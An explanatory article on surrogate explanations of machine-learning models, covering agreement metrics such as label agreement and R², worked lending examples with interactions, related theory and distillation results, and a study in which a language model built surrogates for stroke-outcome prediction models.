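# Surrogate explanations of AI models: why their quality must be measured, and what goes wrong when they are chosen by agreement score

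## What a surrogate explanation is and how its agreement is scored

A surrogate explanation uses a simpler model, the surrogate, to explain a complex one, the target. An analyst fits the surrogate to imitate the target's outputs, then treats what the surrogate shows, such as its rules or weights, as an account of the target. The practice goes back to attempts in the 1990s to extract decision trees from neural networks. Researchers now apply it to insurance pricing, clinical risk scores and large language models.

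Lending shows why someone might want a surrogate. Suppose a bank scores loan applications with a model built from 500 decision trees. The model outputs each applicant's probability of default, and the bank refuses anyone at 0.5 or above. A refused applicant will ask why, and in many places the bank has to answer. In the United States, the federal consumer finance regulator (CFPB) publishes official commentary on the lending rules. Its *Comment for 1002.9* requires the reasons a lender gives to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". European law has a similar requirement, which was applied in a case where an Austrian phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit score. According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the judgment from the Court of Justice of the European Union, the firm behind such a score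 must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, and merely handing over an algorithm is not a sufficient explanation. A single tree with two questions might help a refused applicant in a way that a printout of all 500 trees would not.

### Building a surrogate

The procedure has five steps.

1. Choose inputs. The analyst takes some thousands of past applications, or generates artificial ones.
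2. Query the target. The analyst runs each application through the bank's model and records the output. This requires no access to the model's internals.
3. Fit the surrogate to those recorded outputs. Whether the applicants repaid their loans plays no part here.
4. Score the match between the two models' outputs, preferably on other applications.
5. Read the surrogate as an explanation of the target.

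The Society of Actuaries' *Surrogate Models* describes similar steps for building a surrogate, using car insurance pricing as its example. The surrogate is trained like any other model, except that it is fitted to the target model's predictions instead of real outcomes.

Interpreting the surrogate relies more on assumption than the other steps do. *On the Art and Science of Explainable Machine Learning* (2018), a practitioner's guide, uses a shallow surrogate tree as a flow chart of the complex model. Features that appear high up and often in the tree "are assumed to have high importance" in the complex model, and features directly above or below one another are assumed to have potential interactions in it. The fitting step does not guarantee that either assumption is true.

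A global surrogate is meant to imitate the target on all inputs. A local surrogate is meant to imitate it only near a single input, such as the applicant who has just complained. LIME, a widely used local method, usually fits a small linear model. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues, 2021) describes fitting a local surrogate to inputs sampled around the case in question, with the option of giving nearer ones more weight. A simpler surrogate can reach the same agreement over a smaller region, because a straight line can follow a short stretch of a winding decision boundary but not the whole of it. However, the explanation then holds for fewer applicants, and a region small enough to make the fit perfect may be too small to be useful.

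### Scoring the match

An agreement score measures how closely the surrogate's outputs match the target's on a stated set of inputs. Suppose the analyst's tree outputs 0.75 if the applicant missed a payment in the past year. Otherwise, it outputs 0.55 if debt exceeds 40% of income and 0.15 if it doesn't. Here are five invented borrowers who took out loans before the bank adopted its model, so the bank knows how each loan ended.

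| Borrower | Target's probability | Tree's probability | Target's label | Tree's label | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.15 | accept | accept | repaid |
| B | 0.20 | 0.15 | accept | accept | repaid |
| C | 0.30 | 0.55 | accept | refuse | defaulted |
| D | 0.60 | 0.55 | refuse | refuse | defaulted |
| E | 0.80 | 0.75 | refuse | refuse | repaid |

The simplest score is the share of matching labels:

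label agreement = (number of inputs with the same label) / n

The labels match for every borrower except C, so label agreement is 4/5, or 80%. This score depends only on which side of the threshold each output falls on. If the tree's probability for D had been 0.99, label agreement would still be 80%.

The mean squared difference uses the probabilities themselves. Write f(x) for the target's output on input x and g(x) for the surrogate's:

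mean squared difference = (1/n) × Σ (g(x) − f(x))²

Four of the borrowers contribute 0.05² = 0.0025 each and C contributes 0.25² = 0.0625. The sum is 0.0725 and the mean is 0.0145. Lower is better, but 0.0145 is hard to judge on its own, because it depends on how much the target's outputs vary in the first place. R² builds that in. With m for the mean of the target's outputs:

R² = 1 − Σ (g(x) − f(x))² / Σ (f(x) − m)²

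Here m is 0.40, the lower sum is 0.34, and R² = 1 − 0.0725/0.34, or about 0.79, so the tree reproduces about 79% of the variation in the target's outputs. An R² of 1 means a perfect match, and an R² of 0 means the tree does no better than giving every borrower the average. R² can fall below zero without limit (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026, *Performance metrics in machine learning*).

The literature usually calls agreement "fidelity", but the definition varies between papers. In *ExplainReduce* (2025), fidelity is the average loss between the two models' outputs, so a lower score is better. *BELLATREX* (2022) subtracts the distance between the outputs from 1, so a higher score is better. Poyiadzi and colleagues use "fidelity" and "accuracy" interchangeably, which can cause worse confusion because accuracy normally means how often a model's outputs match real outcomes.

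### High agreement from a constant

Suppose the bank also runs a model that marks applications as fraudulent, and the model outputs "no" for 95 of every 100. A surrogate that outputs "no" for every application would have 95% label agreement with the model, but it would explain nothing because it uses no feature of any application.

The same arithmetic applies to ordinary classifiers, which are scored against real outcomes instead of the target's labels. *Beyond Synthetic Augmentation* (2025) gives the same example, a classifier that never predicts the positive class and is 95% accurate. Baygin and colleagues give a more extreme one, with 99% accuracy when one case in a hundred is positive. Both turn to balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on the "yes" and "no" cases. The constant rule gets 0% of the "yes" cases and 100% of the "no" cases right, so its balanced accuracy is 50%.

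Mean squared difference is no protection. With "yes" coded as 1 and "no" as 0, the constant rule scores 0.05, which looks excellent. R² does catch it: the target's labels have a variance of 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, so R² is 1 − 0.05/0.0475, or about −0.05. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, generalises the idea by comparing the surrogate with any stated reference predictor:

skill = 1 − (surrogate's mean squared difference) / (reference's mean squared difference)

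On the fraud labels, a tree with 96% agreement has a skill of only 1 − 0.04/0.05 = 0.2 relative to a rule that always answers "no". The tree disagrees with the model on 4% of cases, compared with 5% for the constant rule, so it removes a fifth of the disagreement.

Even R² can mislead on imbalanced data, because a single average can hide poor agreement on a small group. *DeforestVis* (2023) acknowledges this limitation in its own kind of global score. For such cases, the catalogue of metrics from DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, includes agreement scores computed separately for each class.

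The score depends on the choice of inputs as well as the formula. Burger separates the fitting distribution, the mix of inputs used to fit the surrogate, from the evaluation distribution, the mix used to compute the score. The overall squared difference is the average of each group's mean squared difference, weighted by the group's share of the evaluation distribution. Suppose the loan tree's mean squared difference is 0.01 for salaried applicants and 0.10 for the self-employed. At a branch where nine applicants in ten are salaried, the overall figure is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.019. At a branch where nine in ten are self-employed, it is 0.091 for the same tree and the same target, and both figures are correct.

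The inputs used for scoring must also be new to the surrogate, because a tree with enough branches can reproduce the target's output on every application in the fitting set and still get the next one wrong. Held-out data are inputs that the analyst keeps out of both fitting and tuning and uses only for the final score. The outputs to compare against are easier to get for a surrogate than for an ordinary model, because a bank can query its own model at once but must wait years to learn whether a loan was repaid. The amount of held-out data is therefore limited only by the supply of realistic applications.

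### Matching the target, matching the world, describing the mechanism

An agreement score measures how closely a surrogate's outputs match the target's, not how closely they match the world. In the table above, the target is right about A, B and D, an accuracy of 60%. The tree is right about those three and C, an accuracy of 80%. The disagreement over C lowers the tree's agreement score but raises its accuracy. A surrogate can also match its target better than it matches the world. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) reports a linear surrogate for medical insurance costs with an R² of 0.92 against its target but only 0.67 against the real costs. A difference between agreement and accuracy is not a defect in a surrogate. A good imitation repeats the target's mistakes, and an analyst who wants to understand the target should want it to.

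It is harder to tell whether the surrogate describes how the target works. Suppose the bank's model ignores debt and relies heavily on postcode, and most of the heavily indebted applicants in the bank's records live in the same few postcodes. A tree that uses debt will then match the target very well, but an applicant who reads the tree, pays off the debt and applies again will be refused again. The bank's letter would also conflict with the CFPB commentary, which requires the reasons for a scored refusal to relate only to factors that the system actually scored. The agreement score could reveal the error only if the evaluation distribution contained enough people with heavy debts and good postcodes, or the reverse.

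Better inputs do not entirely remove the problem, since two programs can give the same answer to every input but compute it differently. A faithful explanation correctly describes what the target responds to or how it computes, which requires more than matching outputs. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of 362 publications on evaluating explanations, defines fidelity in this demanding sense, as reflecting "the model's true reasoning". Yet for surrogates, it counts 34 publications that supply a test comparing outputs and only three that supply a test of what it calls internal faithfulness. Much of the literature thus measures output agreement but calls it fidelity. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), a comparison of language models, found that agreement in predictions did not imply agreement in attributions, which are statements of how much each input feature contributed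 to an output.

### Unknown until computed, then used to choose

An analyst can rarely tell in advance how well a surrogate will match its target. The practitioner's guide *On the Art and Science of Explainable Machine Learning* warns that there are "few theoretical guarantees" that a surrogate tree represents its target, and recommends measuring the error every time. The match depends partly on the surrogate's form. In *When stakes are high* (2020), researchers imitated insurance models on six datasets. Generalised linear models, which are formulas that add up the effects of separate factors, captured 90% of the target's variance on average. Decision trees and plain linear models fell short of that by 12% and 15% of the variance. Researchers' expectations can also be wrong. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), they expected tree models to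 be the hardest to describe, but neural networks were harder.

People build several surrogates, score each one and keep the one with the highest score. *BELLATREX*, for instance, picks its settings by how closely the result matches the target. This is sensible, but the winning score tends to overstate how well the surrogate matches the target. If ten trees each match the target on exactly 80% of all applicants, and each is scored on its own random sample of 100, chance alone will typically move the scores about four points either way. The best of the ten will score about 86% on average, but on fresh held-out data it would average 80%. Dembinsky and colleagues raise the same worry about explanation methods that optimise a metric during construction and then report it as evidence of quality.

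Testing on held-out data does not solve the problem of choosing between explanations that differ in content. If one tree uses debt and another uses postcode, and both match the bank's model on about 90% of new applications, a few borderline cases will decide which tree the bank chooses. The bank may then send thousands of letters giving a reason its model never used.

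## A two-input example: why agreement has to be measured

A target with only two inputs is enough to show how a surrogate can score well and still give the wrong reason. Suppose the bank's model looks at two facts about each applicant. Let x1 be +1 if the applicant already has a loan and −1 if not, and let x2 be +1 if the applicant is salaried and −1 if self-employed. The model multiplies them:

f = x1·x2

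The bank accepts at +1 and refuses at −1. An existing loan therefore helps a salaried applicant, perhaps as evidence of a repayment record, but gets a self-employed one refused. The effect of each fact depends entirely on the other, which statisticians call an interaction.

The surrogate is linear, so it can only add up separate effects:

g = w0 + w1·x1 + w2·x2

The analyst chooses the weights that make the mean squared difference between g and f as small as possible.

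### One target, several scores

In a population where all four combinations of the two facts are equally common, half of the applicants with a loan get +1 and half get −1. The same is true of applicants without a loan, the salaried and the self-employed, so neither fact on its own helps to predict the output. The mean squared difference is 1 + w0² + w1² + w2², which is smallest when every weight is zero, so the best linear surrogate is the constant 0. The target's outputs have a variance of 1, so R² = 1 − 1/1 = 0.

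Now suppose 95% of applicants are salaried, with loans still evenly split in both groups. The output equals x1 for 95% of applicants and −x1 for the other 5%, so the best weight on x1 is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. The best weight on x2 is 0, because the bank accepts half of each group. The surrogate is therefore g = 0.9·x1. Its error is 0.1 for salaried applicants and 1.9 for self-employed ones, so the mean squared difference is 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 3.61 = 0.19 and R² is 0.81. The surrogate has the same sign as the output for 95% of applicants.

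Many analysts would accept a surrogate with those scores. But anyone who reads it will conclude that employment has no effect, even though changing x2 reverses the decision for every applicant. The surrogate gives the wrong sign for every self-employed applicant, so agreement within that group is 0%.

The table repeats the calculation for other shares of salaried applicants. Its last column keeps the surrogate 0.9·x1 and scores it on each population.

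| Salaried | Best linear surrogate | Its R² | Signs that agree | R² of 0.9·x1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | x1 | 1 | 100% | 0.99 |
| 95% | 0.9·x1 | 0.81 | 95% | 0.81 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | (no sign) | −0.81 |
| 5% | −0.9·x1 | 0.81 | 95% | −2.43 |

The target is the same in every row. When everyone is salaried, the surrogate matches the target perfectly, but the data contain no information about the effect of employment. When only 5% are salaried, the score is as high as at 95%, but the loan has the opposite effect in the surrogate.

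The formula for the score matters too. On the balanced population, an analyst who maximised label agreement instead of R² could reach 75% with the sign of x1 + x2 − 1, which matches the target on three of the four combinations. The sign of −x1 − x2 − 1 also scores 75%, even though a loan and a salary both help in the first surrogate and both hurt in the second.

### How much interaction is too much

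Few real models consist of nothing but an interaction. A slightly more general target gives each input an effect of its own, of size a, and an interaction of size b:

f = a(x1 + x2) + b·x1·x2

On the balanced population, x1, x2 and x1·x2 each have a variance of 1 and are uncorrelated with one another. The variance of f is therefore a² + a² + b² = 2a² + b². The best linear surrogate is a(x1 + x2), which leaves out b·x1·x2 and so has a mean squared difference of b². Hence

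R² = 1 − b²/(2a² + b²) = 2a²/(2a² + b²)

R² is 1/3 if b is twice a, 2/3 if a and b are equal, and 18/19 (about 0.95) if a is three times b.

In the middle case, with a = b = 1, the target outputs 3 for a salaried applicant with a loan and −1 for everyone else. Gaining a loan therefore raises the output by 4 for salaried applicants and doesn't change it for self-employed ones. The surrogate x1 + x2 gives an increase of 2 for both groups, which is the average effect but is wrong for every applicant.

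This formula gives a surrogate's score before anyone has built the surrogate. An analyst can calculate the score in advance if they know the target's interactions, the mix of inputs and the range of functions the surrogate can express, provided the fitting procedure finds the best of those functions. The score's unpredictability comes from missing knowledge, not from chance. For this target, an analyst who knows everything except the ratio of b to a can say only that R² lies somewhere between 0 and 1. Plumb, Perer and colleagues (2019) wrote in *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability* that the quality of after-the-fact explanations "can be unpredictable". They were referring to explanations of arbitrary models, for which analysts usually lack this knowledge.

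### What the analyst would have to know

The number of features is not a reliable substitute for knowing how they interact when predicting how well an explanation will match a model. *Developing a Fidelity Evaluation Approach for Interpretable Machine Learning* (Velmurugan, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) tested two explanation methods on six public datasets of tabular data: LIME and SHAP, which divides a prediction among the features by a rule from game theory. In part of the study, the model being explained was a single decision tree, so it was possible to see which features the tree had used in each case and count how many of them the explanation ranked highly. LIME recovered 99.8% of them on diabetes data with eight features, but only 75.6% on income data with 104. SHAP recovered 94.0% on the diabetes data and 99.2% on the income data.

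The number of features does not fully explain this pattern, because LIME recovered only 80.3% with 12 features on the bike-rental data. SHAP's lead on the income data also reversed when the researchers measured the share of top-ranked features that the tree had used, which was 96% for LIME and 85% for SHAP. Velmurugan and colleagues concluded that the result depended on how the target and the explainer worked and on the complexity of the model and data, and that neither method was clearly better.

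In a further test, the researchers changed the important features slightly, within the range that the explanation treated as relevant, and checked that the target's output stayed the same. Both methods scored a perfect 1 on all three datasets with numerical outcomes, but 0 on the companion test, in which values just outside the range should have changed the output. The researchers think the changes were probably too small to move any case to a different leaf of the tree. If so, the scores reflected the size of the changes more than the quality of the explanations. All the targets were trees or sets of trees, so the study provides little evidence about neural networks. It does suggest that guessing from surface properties is risky, as did the clinical models whose difficulty researchers misjudged.

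The change of sign in the table also happens with a real neural network when the mix of inputs changes. Poyiadzi and colleagues trained a network to separate two interlocking crescents of points, then chose one point and fitted linear surrogates to 2,000 inputs sampled from a circle around it. The first feature's coefficient was positive with the widest circle and negative with smaller ones. Agreement rose as the circle shrank, then levelled off. They also fitted 500 surrogates at each radius, each to a fresh sample of 200 inputs. The average coefficient of one feature still crossed zero as the radius grew, so an unlucky sample does not explain the reversal.

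A theorem puts a floor under this kind of failure. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, showed that eight popular explanation methods, LIME among them, all fit a simple function to the target around one input, and that they differ only in the neighbourhood they use and in how they measure error. They then defined the distance between a target f and a class of surrogates G:

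d(f, G) = the smallest worst-case error that any member of G can achieve over all inputs

However well a surrogate from G fits one neighbourhood, its worst error on some other neighbourhood is at least d(f, G). The surrogate belongs to G, so its worst error over all inputs is at least d(f, G), the smallest worst error in the class. It has that same worst error on any neighbourhood containing the input where the error occurs.

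When f = x1·x2, the surrogates are linear and error is the squared difference, the distance is 1, which the constant 0 achieves. The surrogate 0.9·x1 does worse, with an error of 3.61 on self-employed applicants. Han and colleagues call their result a "no free lunch" theorem. Its one exception is when the target belongs to the surrogate's class, because the distance is then zero and one surrogate can be right everywhere.

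The theorem is weaker than its name suggests. It guarantees that a bad neighbourhood exists, but that neighbourhood may contain only applicants the bank will never see. It also doesn't stop an analyst from getting a good fit in one chosen neighbourhood. The experiments are more useful as a practical warning, because the method that did best depended on the choice of test inputs. Han and colleagues explained 100 predictions of a neural network trained on life-expectancy data, then changed the features that each explanation ranked as least important, expecting the output to change little. When they set those features to zero, LIME and four other methods did best. When they added random noise instead, two gradient-based methods did best.

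**What the surrogate can express.** A linear formula cannot represent x1·x2, but a decision tree can: it asks about the loan, then about employment, and matches the target on every applicant. Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, worked out how far such guarantees extend. They considered targets that answer yes or no, and trees built from a fixed stock of simple questions. For any such target and stock of questions, exactly one of these is true:

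- On some mix of inputs, trees cannot get arbitrarily close to the target.
- Trees can get as close as anyone likes on every mix, but no limit on their depth, even one that rises with the agreement demanded, holds across mixes.
- A single fixed depth is enough for every mix of inputs and every level of agreement.

Suppose a target answers yes inside a circle and no outside it. Decision trees that can test only one coordinate fail on some mixes of inputs. Trees that can cut the plane along any straight line can succeed, but they are likely to need more and more cuts as the inputs concentrate near the circle's edge. If no inputs fall in a thin band just outside the edge, a polygon with its sides in that band separates the two answers, so a fixed number of cuts is enough.

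The last item on the list is a surprisingly strong guarantee because it holds without any knowledge of the inputs. But to use it, the analyst must know enough about the target to tell which case applies, and with a black box the analyst usually doesn't. Bressan and colleagues also prove only that a suitable tree exists and don't address how to find it.

Fitting can miss the best surrogate, as the two-input target shows. Most tree-fitting programs choose one question at a time, taking whichever reduces the error most. On the balanced population, a question about either the loan or employment leaves two groups that both average 0, so neither question reduces the error. A program that requires an improvement at every step therefore stops before its first question, with an R² of 0, although a tree with two levels of questions would score 1. Linear surrogates avoid this problem because least squares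 has an exact solution.

There is no such assurance for neural networks. The best evidence comes from knowledge distillation, in which engineers train one network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. The student is not meant to explain the teacher, but it is fitted in the same way as a surrogate. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) gave the student the same architecture as the teacher, so at least one set of weights, the teacher's own, would have produced a perfect match.

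With a small network and handwritten digits, the student agreed with the teacher on over 99% of test images. With a larger network and photographs in 100 categories, test agreement stayed below 80% even after the researchers added synthetic images. In a simplified version of the experiment, agreement on the images the student had trained on was 78.95% after 300 passes through the data and 83.3% after 5,000 passes, which is far more than engineers normally run.

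To find out why, Stanton and colleagues started the student from a blend of the teacher's final weights and random ones. When the teacher's weights made up a quarter or less of the blend, the trained student still matched the teacher poorly. At 37.5%, agreement jumped to nearly 100%. The student therefore had enough capacity to match the teacher, but from a random start, training settled on a different and worse solution. More data did not solve the problem either, because extra images raised agreement on the test set but made the teacher harder to match on the training images.

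Those experiments used image classifiers from 2021. In *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) tested distillation on language models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters across 19 tasks. Distillation improved the average performance of the smaller students by up to 10%, but better students did not reliably agree more with their teachers on mathematical problems or follow the same reasoning steps. Most of these students were smaller than their teachers, so this experiment, unlike the earlier one, cannot show whether the mismatch came from poor fitting or too little capacity. It does show that good performance was not evidence of a close match in this newer kind of model either.

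### Where a forecast is possible

Analysts sometimes know more about a target than its outputs, and then they can say something in advance. The cleanest case is a smooth target and a small neighbourhood. Suppose the target's gradient, its slope in each direction, changes at a rate of at most L, so that moving a distance s changes the gradient by at most L·s. Use the tangent line at the input in question as the surrogate. At distance s, the slopes of target and tangent differ by at most L·s, and adding up those differences out to a radius r gives

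largest error ≤ ∫₀ʳ L·s ds = L·r²/2

With L = 8, the error within a radius of 0.1 is at most 8 × 0.01/2 = 0.04. Within a radius of 0.5 the limit is 1.0, which is no help if the target outputs a probability. A changing slope makes the target harder to imitate, but steepness alone does not. As Plumb and colleagues point out, a linear model with large coefficients is steep everywhere and still easy to imitate.

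Unlike most agreement scores, the bound holds for every mix of inputs inside the radius. It also limits the mean squared difference of a linear surrogate fitted by least squares in the same region, because that difference cannot exceed the tangent's. But the bound does not guarantee a high R². For example, f = 4x² has L = 8. Within a radius of 0.1 around x = 0, its outputs run from 0 to 0.04 and its tangent is a flat line at 0, so the error stays within the bound of 0.04. The flat line, however, reproduces none of the variation in the outputs. If the inputs are spread symmetrically around 0, the best linear surrogate is also flat, and its R² is 0.

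Recent theory supports the condition on the slope. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions that the output alone would have allowed. They proved that the gradient at a point is uninformative if all we know is that the target is differentiable, even with a cap on its steepness. The target could bend sharply in a tiny region around the point, so it could have any permitted gradient there without changing its outputs on a finite sample of other inputs. The gradient becomes informative if it is bounded and can change only at a limited rate. However, an explanation can count as informative even if it rules out only a few possibilities very close to the point.

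The analyst cannot establish L from queries alone, because the target may bend sharply between any two inputs tried. Someone with the model's formula or weights may be able to derive a limit, but only if the model is smooth. The bank's 500 trees produce outputs that jump, so no L exists for them. Neural networks built from the common ReLU unit have kinks where the gradient changes abruptly, so no finite L exists for them either.

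Pilot queries need no access to the model's internals. *Estimating Learnability in the Sublinear Data Regime* (Kong and Valiant, 2018) showed that estimating how well the best linear function would do takes less data than finding that function. With d features, fitting takes on the order of d examples, but the estimate takes on the order of √d. A simple version takes two random inputs, multiplies the target's two outputs together, and multiplies the result by the sum over all features of the products of the inputs' values. The average over all pairs estimates the variance that the best linear function explains. A hundred queries give 4,950 pairs, which is why a small number of queries can be enough. The error shrinks roughly in proportion to √(d + n)/n for n queries. With 10,000 features and 2,000 queries, that quantity is about 0.05, even though the data are still far too few to determine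 10,000 weights.

This version allows a target of any form, apart from a mild condition on extreme values, but it requires features that are uncorrelated and have equal variance, or whose correlations the analyst knows. Kong and Valiant also proved that without any such assumption about the features, an analyst with fewer than about d examples cannot distinguish a perfectly linear target from pure noise. Surrogate builders often generate the inputs themselves, so they can choose a mix that meets the requirement. For decision trees, *Estimating decision tree learnability with polylogarithmic sample complexity* (Blanc, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) proves that an analyst can estimate the error of a tree from exponentially fewer labelled examples than building it takes. The guarantee covers monotone targets, in which raising an input never lowers the output, so it does not apply to the target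 x1·x2.

A pilot is more a small measurement than a prediction, and it estimates only the agreement score. If 95% of applicants are salaried, a good pilot would correctly estimate R² at about 0.81, but this would not help the analyst learn that employment matters.

Measures of interaction strength help compare surrogates of different kinds. *Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2022) defines interaction strength as the fraction of the target's variance that main effects, meaning the separate effects of single features, cannot explain. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (2019) defines interactions in the same way. For the two-input target with balanced inputs, this fraction is b²/(2a² + b²), which equals 1 − R². More generally, a surrogate that only adds up separate effects cannot have an R² higher than 1 minus this fraction, even if those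 effects are curved.

To measure interaction strength, though, the analyst must query the target across the whole mix of inputs and find the best main-effects model, which is itself a surrogate. *midr* (2025) makes this connection explicit by building a surrogate that minimises the "uninterpreted variation ratio", the share of variation that the surrogate leaves out. The analyst decides whether to allow main effects only or interactions as well. The result holds only for the mix of inputs used. For x1·x2, interaction strength is 1 on the balanced population and 0.19 when 95% of applicants are salaried.

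Designers can train the target to be easy to imitate instead of forecasting whether it will be. Plumb and colleagues proposed ExpO, which adds a penalty to the target's training. For each training input, ExpO samples nearby points, fits a linear model to the target's outputs there, and penalises the squared difference between the two. This trains the target to be both accurate and locally close to linear.

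On most of their datasets, agreement with LIME's explanations improved by at least 25%, and often by more than half, with little change in accuracy. For one house in a housing dataset, the mean squared difference fell from 1.15 to 0.02. This was a much larger improvement than average. Over the whole dataset, the same version of the method reduced the average difference from 0.14 to 0.064. The researchers also asked people recruited online to raise a predicted house price by changing one feature at a time, guided by the explanations. Participants needed 8.00 steps on average with the ExpO model and 11.45 with an ordinary one. Of the 54 participants whose results counted, 28 found the ExpO explanations more useful, 11 preferred the ordinary model's and 15 had no preference.

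ExpO requires control over the target's training, so a bank that is still building its model can use it, but an auditor who can only query the finished model cannot. The user must also choose in advance how large a neighbourhood to make nearly linear. Even with that control, the results varied too much between datasets to be assumed without testing. The mean squared difference fell only from 0.110 to 0.079 on data about crime in American communities, but from 0.033 to 0.0025 on data about red wine. The researchers found this variation by scoring the explanations on test data.

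## Stroke-risk models described by a language model

In November 2026 Zhiyu Liu and Xinyu Yang, two medical researchers in Tianjin, had a language model explain 32 models that predict what happens to people after a stroke. In their study, *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, neural networks were harder to imitate than the tree models the researchers had expected to be hardest. They also checked the language model's written claims about each predictive model and found them much less reliable than its surrogates.

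### The models and the test

The data come from a trial of aspirin and heparin that ran from 1991 to 1996. *The International Stroke Trial database* (Sandercock, Niewada and Członkowska, 2011) covers 19,435 patients from 467 hospitals in 36 countries, with follow-up more than 99% complete. Liu and Yang used 25 facts that doctors recorded when each patient joined, such as age, blood pressure and drowsiness. They trained models on the 11,749 patients who joined up to March 1995 and kept the 7,686 who joined later for testing.

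One set of models predicted death within six months, and the other predicted death or dependency at six months. Each set had four kinds of model:

- a logistic regression, which adds up separate effects, with curves for age, blood pressure and hours since the stroke, and two interactions chosen in advance
- an explainable boosting machine, which also adds up separate effects but learns their shapes as small steps, and includes up to ten pairwise interactions
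- gradient-boosted trees, a sum of many small decision trees
- a small neural network with one or two hidden layers.

The researchers made three copies of each of these eight clean models and planted one flaw in each copy. The first copy predicted too low a risk for a subgroup, such as women who had lost half their field of vision. The second reversed the effect of a known risk factor, so that drowsy patients, for instance, seemed safer than alert ones. The third had an abrupt jump in risk at an arbitrary point, such as a systolic blood pressure of 159. The subgroup errors and the jumps were 1.0 in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the chance that something happens and the chance that it doesn't. An upward jump of that size would raise a predicted risk of 21.5%, about the share of later patients who died, to 43%.

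OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then audited each of the 32 models three times, without knowing which had flaws. It could run calculations and query the target about patients it made up, but it saw no patient records and none of the target's internals. A typical run took 16 minutes. The reply had to contain a list of problems in the model, a list of relationships that medical knowledge would not predict, and a surrogate for the log-odds in this form:

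g(x) = c + Σ aᵢ·xᵢ + Σ bⱼ·max(xⱼ − kⱼ, 0) + Σ dᵢⱼ·xᵢ·xⱼ

The first sum contains straight-line effects. The second contains hinges, which are zero until an input reaches the value k and then rise or fall in a straight line. The third contains products of two inputs, which represent interactions.

The researchers fixed the judging rules before the first run, and a program applied them. The program computed R² between the surrogate's log-odds and the target's on the later patients' inputs. For comparison, the researchers fitted a 42-term surrogate of the sort an analyst might build, with curves for the continuous inputs, straight-line effects for the others, and two interactions.

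### Which targets were hard to imitate

GPT-6 Astra's surrogates had a mean R² of 0.976, compared with 0.959 for the analyst's, and scored higher on 28 of the 32 targets. The C statistic in the table measures how well the clean models predict. It is the chance that a model predicts a higher risk for a patient who had the outcome than for one who did not, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Kind of target | C statistic | R², GPT-6 Astra's surrogate | R², analyst's surrogate |
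|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.794 | 0.995 | 0.988 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.794 | 0.990 | 0.973 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.792 | 0.977 | 0.948 |
| Neural network | 0.789–0.791 | 0.941 | 0.925 |

The targets' own performance was almost no guide to these differences. All eight clean models predicted about equally well, yet GPT-6 Astra's surrogates failed to explain 0.5% of the variation in the logistic regressions' outputs and 5.9% in the neural networks'. The mean share of variation explained was above the researchers' standard of 0.95 overall, but below it for the neural networks.

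The trees were easier to approximate than expected, perhaps because 21 of the 25 stroke inputs are yes-or-no facts. An input with two values allows only one step, which a straight-line term reproduces exactly. For continuous inputs, straight lines and hinges can only approximate the steps in a tree's output, so it was reasonable to expect the trees to be hardest. *SAILS* (2026), which fits smooth additive surrogates, scored lowest on boosted trees and suggests the steps as the reason, although those scores were still 0.999. If the yes-or-no inputs are the reason the trees were easier here, data with more continuous measurements could reverse the order.

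Liu and Yang do not explain why the networks were harder. The networks probably depended more on interactions, including some among three or more inputs, which neither surrogate can represent. The analyst's surrogate suggests this because it consists almost entirely of separate effects and ranks the four kinds of target in the same order. This evidence is indirect, since that surrogate also misses steps and fine curves. Still, a quick 42-term fit would have predicted the order correctly, while the researchers did not when they relied on their knowledge of the model types.

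Some neural networks can be imitated closely, and larger ones are not necessarily harder to imitate. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, had already tested GPT-6 Astra on networks trained on simulated patients. When it had a calculation tool, its surrogates reached an R² of 0.96 to 0.98 on networks with 38,401 weights and 0.88 to 0.91 on networks with 353 weights.

Which model is easier to imitate can also depend on the type of model used to imitate it. Jiménez and Pujol (2026), in *Smoothing the Black-Box*, copied several kinds of classifier using queries alone. The copies were also complex models, so they did not explain the classifiers. On data shaped like two spirals, small neural-network copies disagreed with a neural-network target on 1.9% of inputs and with a boosted-tree target on 2.3%. Boosted-tree copies disagreed with the neural network on 1.3% of inputs and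 with the boosted trees on only 0.6%.

The stroke study can't settle how these factors combine. It has 32 targets, but the researchers trained only two models of each kind and made the other six by adding flaws to those two. The result that networks were harder than trees therefore rests on two networks and two tree models, all trained on the same patients.

*Interpreting Random Forests* (Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues, 2026) makes a much broader comparison, testing 12 ways of explaining random forests on 67 real and benchmark datasets. A random forest averages many decision trees. SLIM, a method that divides the inputs with a small tree and fits a separate formula in each branch, matched the forest most closely on 23 of the 28 datasets with numerical outcomes. But on three of the datasets a single linear formula did better than SLIM, so a researcher who had tried only one of those three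 would have drawn the wrong general conclusion.

### The price in length

The instructions let GPT-6 Astra use as many terms as it needed. Its surrogates had a median of 128 terms, about a quarter had more than 144, and the longest had 347. The median surrogate contained about 25 products of two inputs. GPT-6 Astra used three times as many terms as the analyst to reduce the unexplained variation from 4.1% to 2.4%.

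A surrogate with 128 terms is hard to read even though each term is simple. To find the effect of one more year of age for a patient, a doctor would take the straight-line coefficient for age, add the coefficient of every age hinge the patient has passed, and then, for each product involving age, add its coefficient times the patient's value for the other input. Liu and Yang acknowledge that the result is "not an account that a clinician reads at a glance". They did not ask for shorter versions, so nobody knows how many terms were needed to reach that score.

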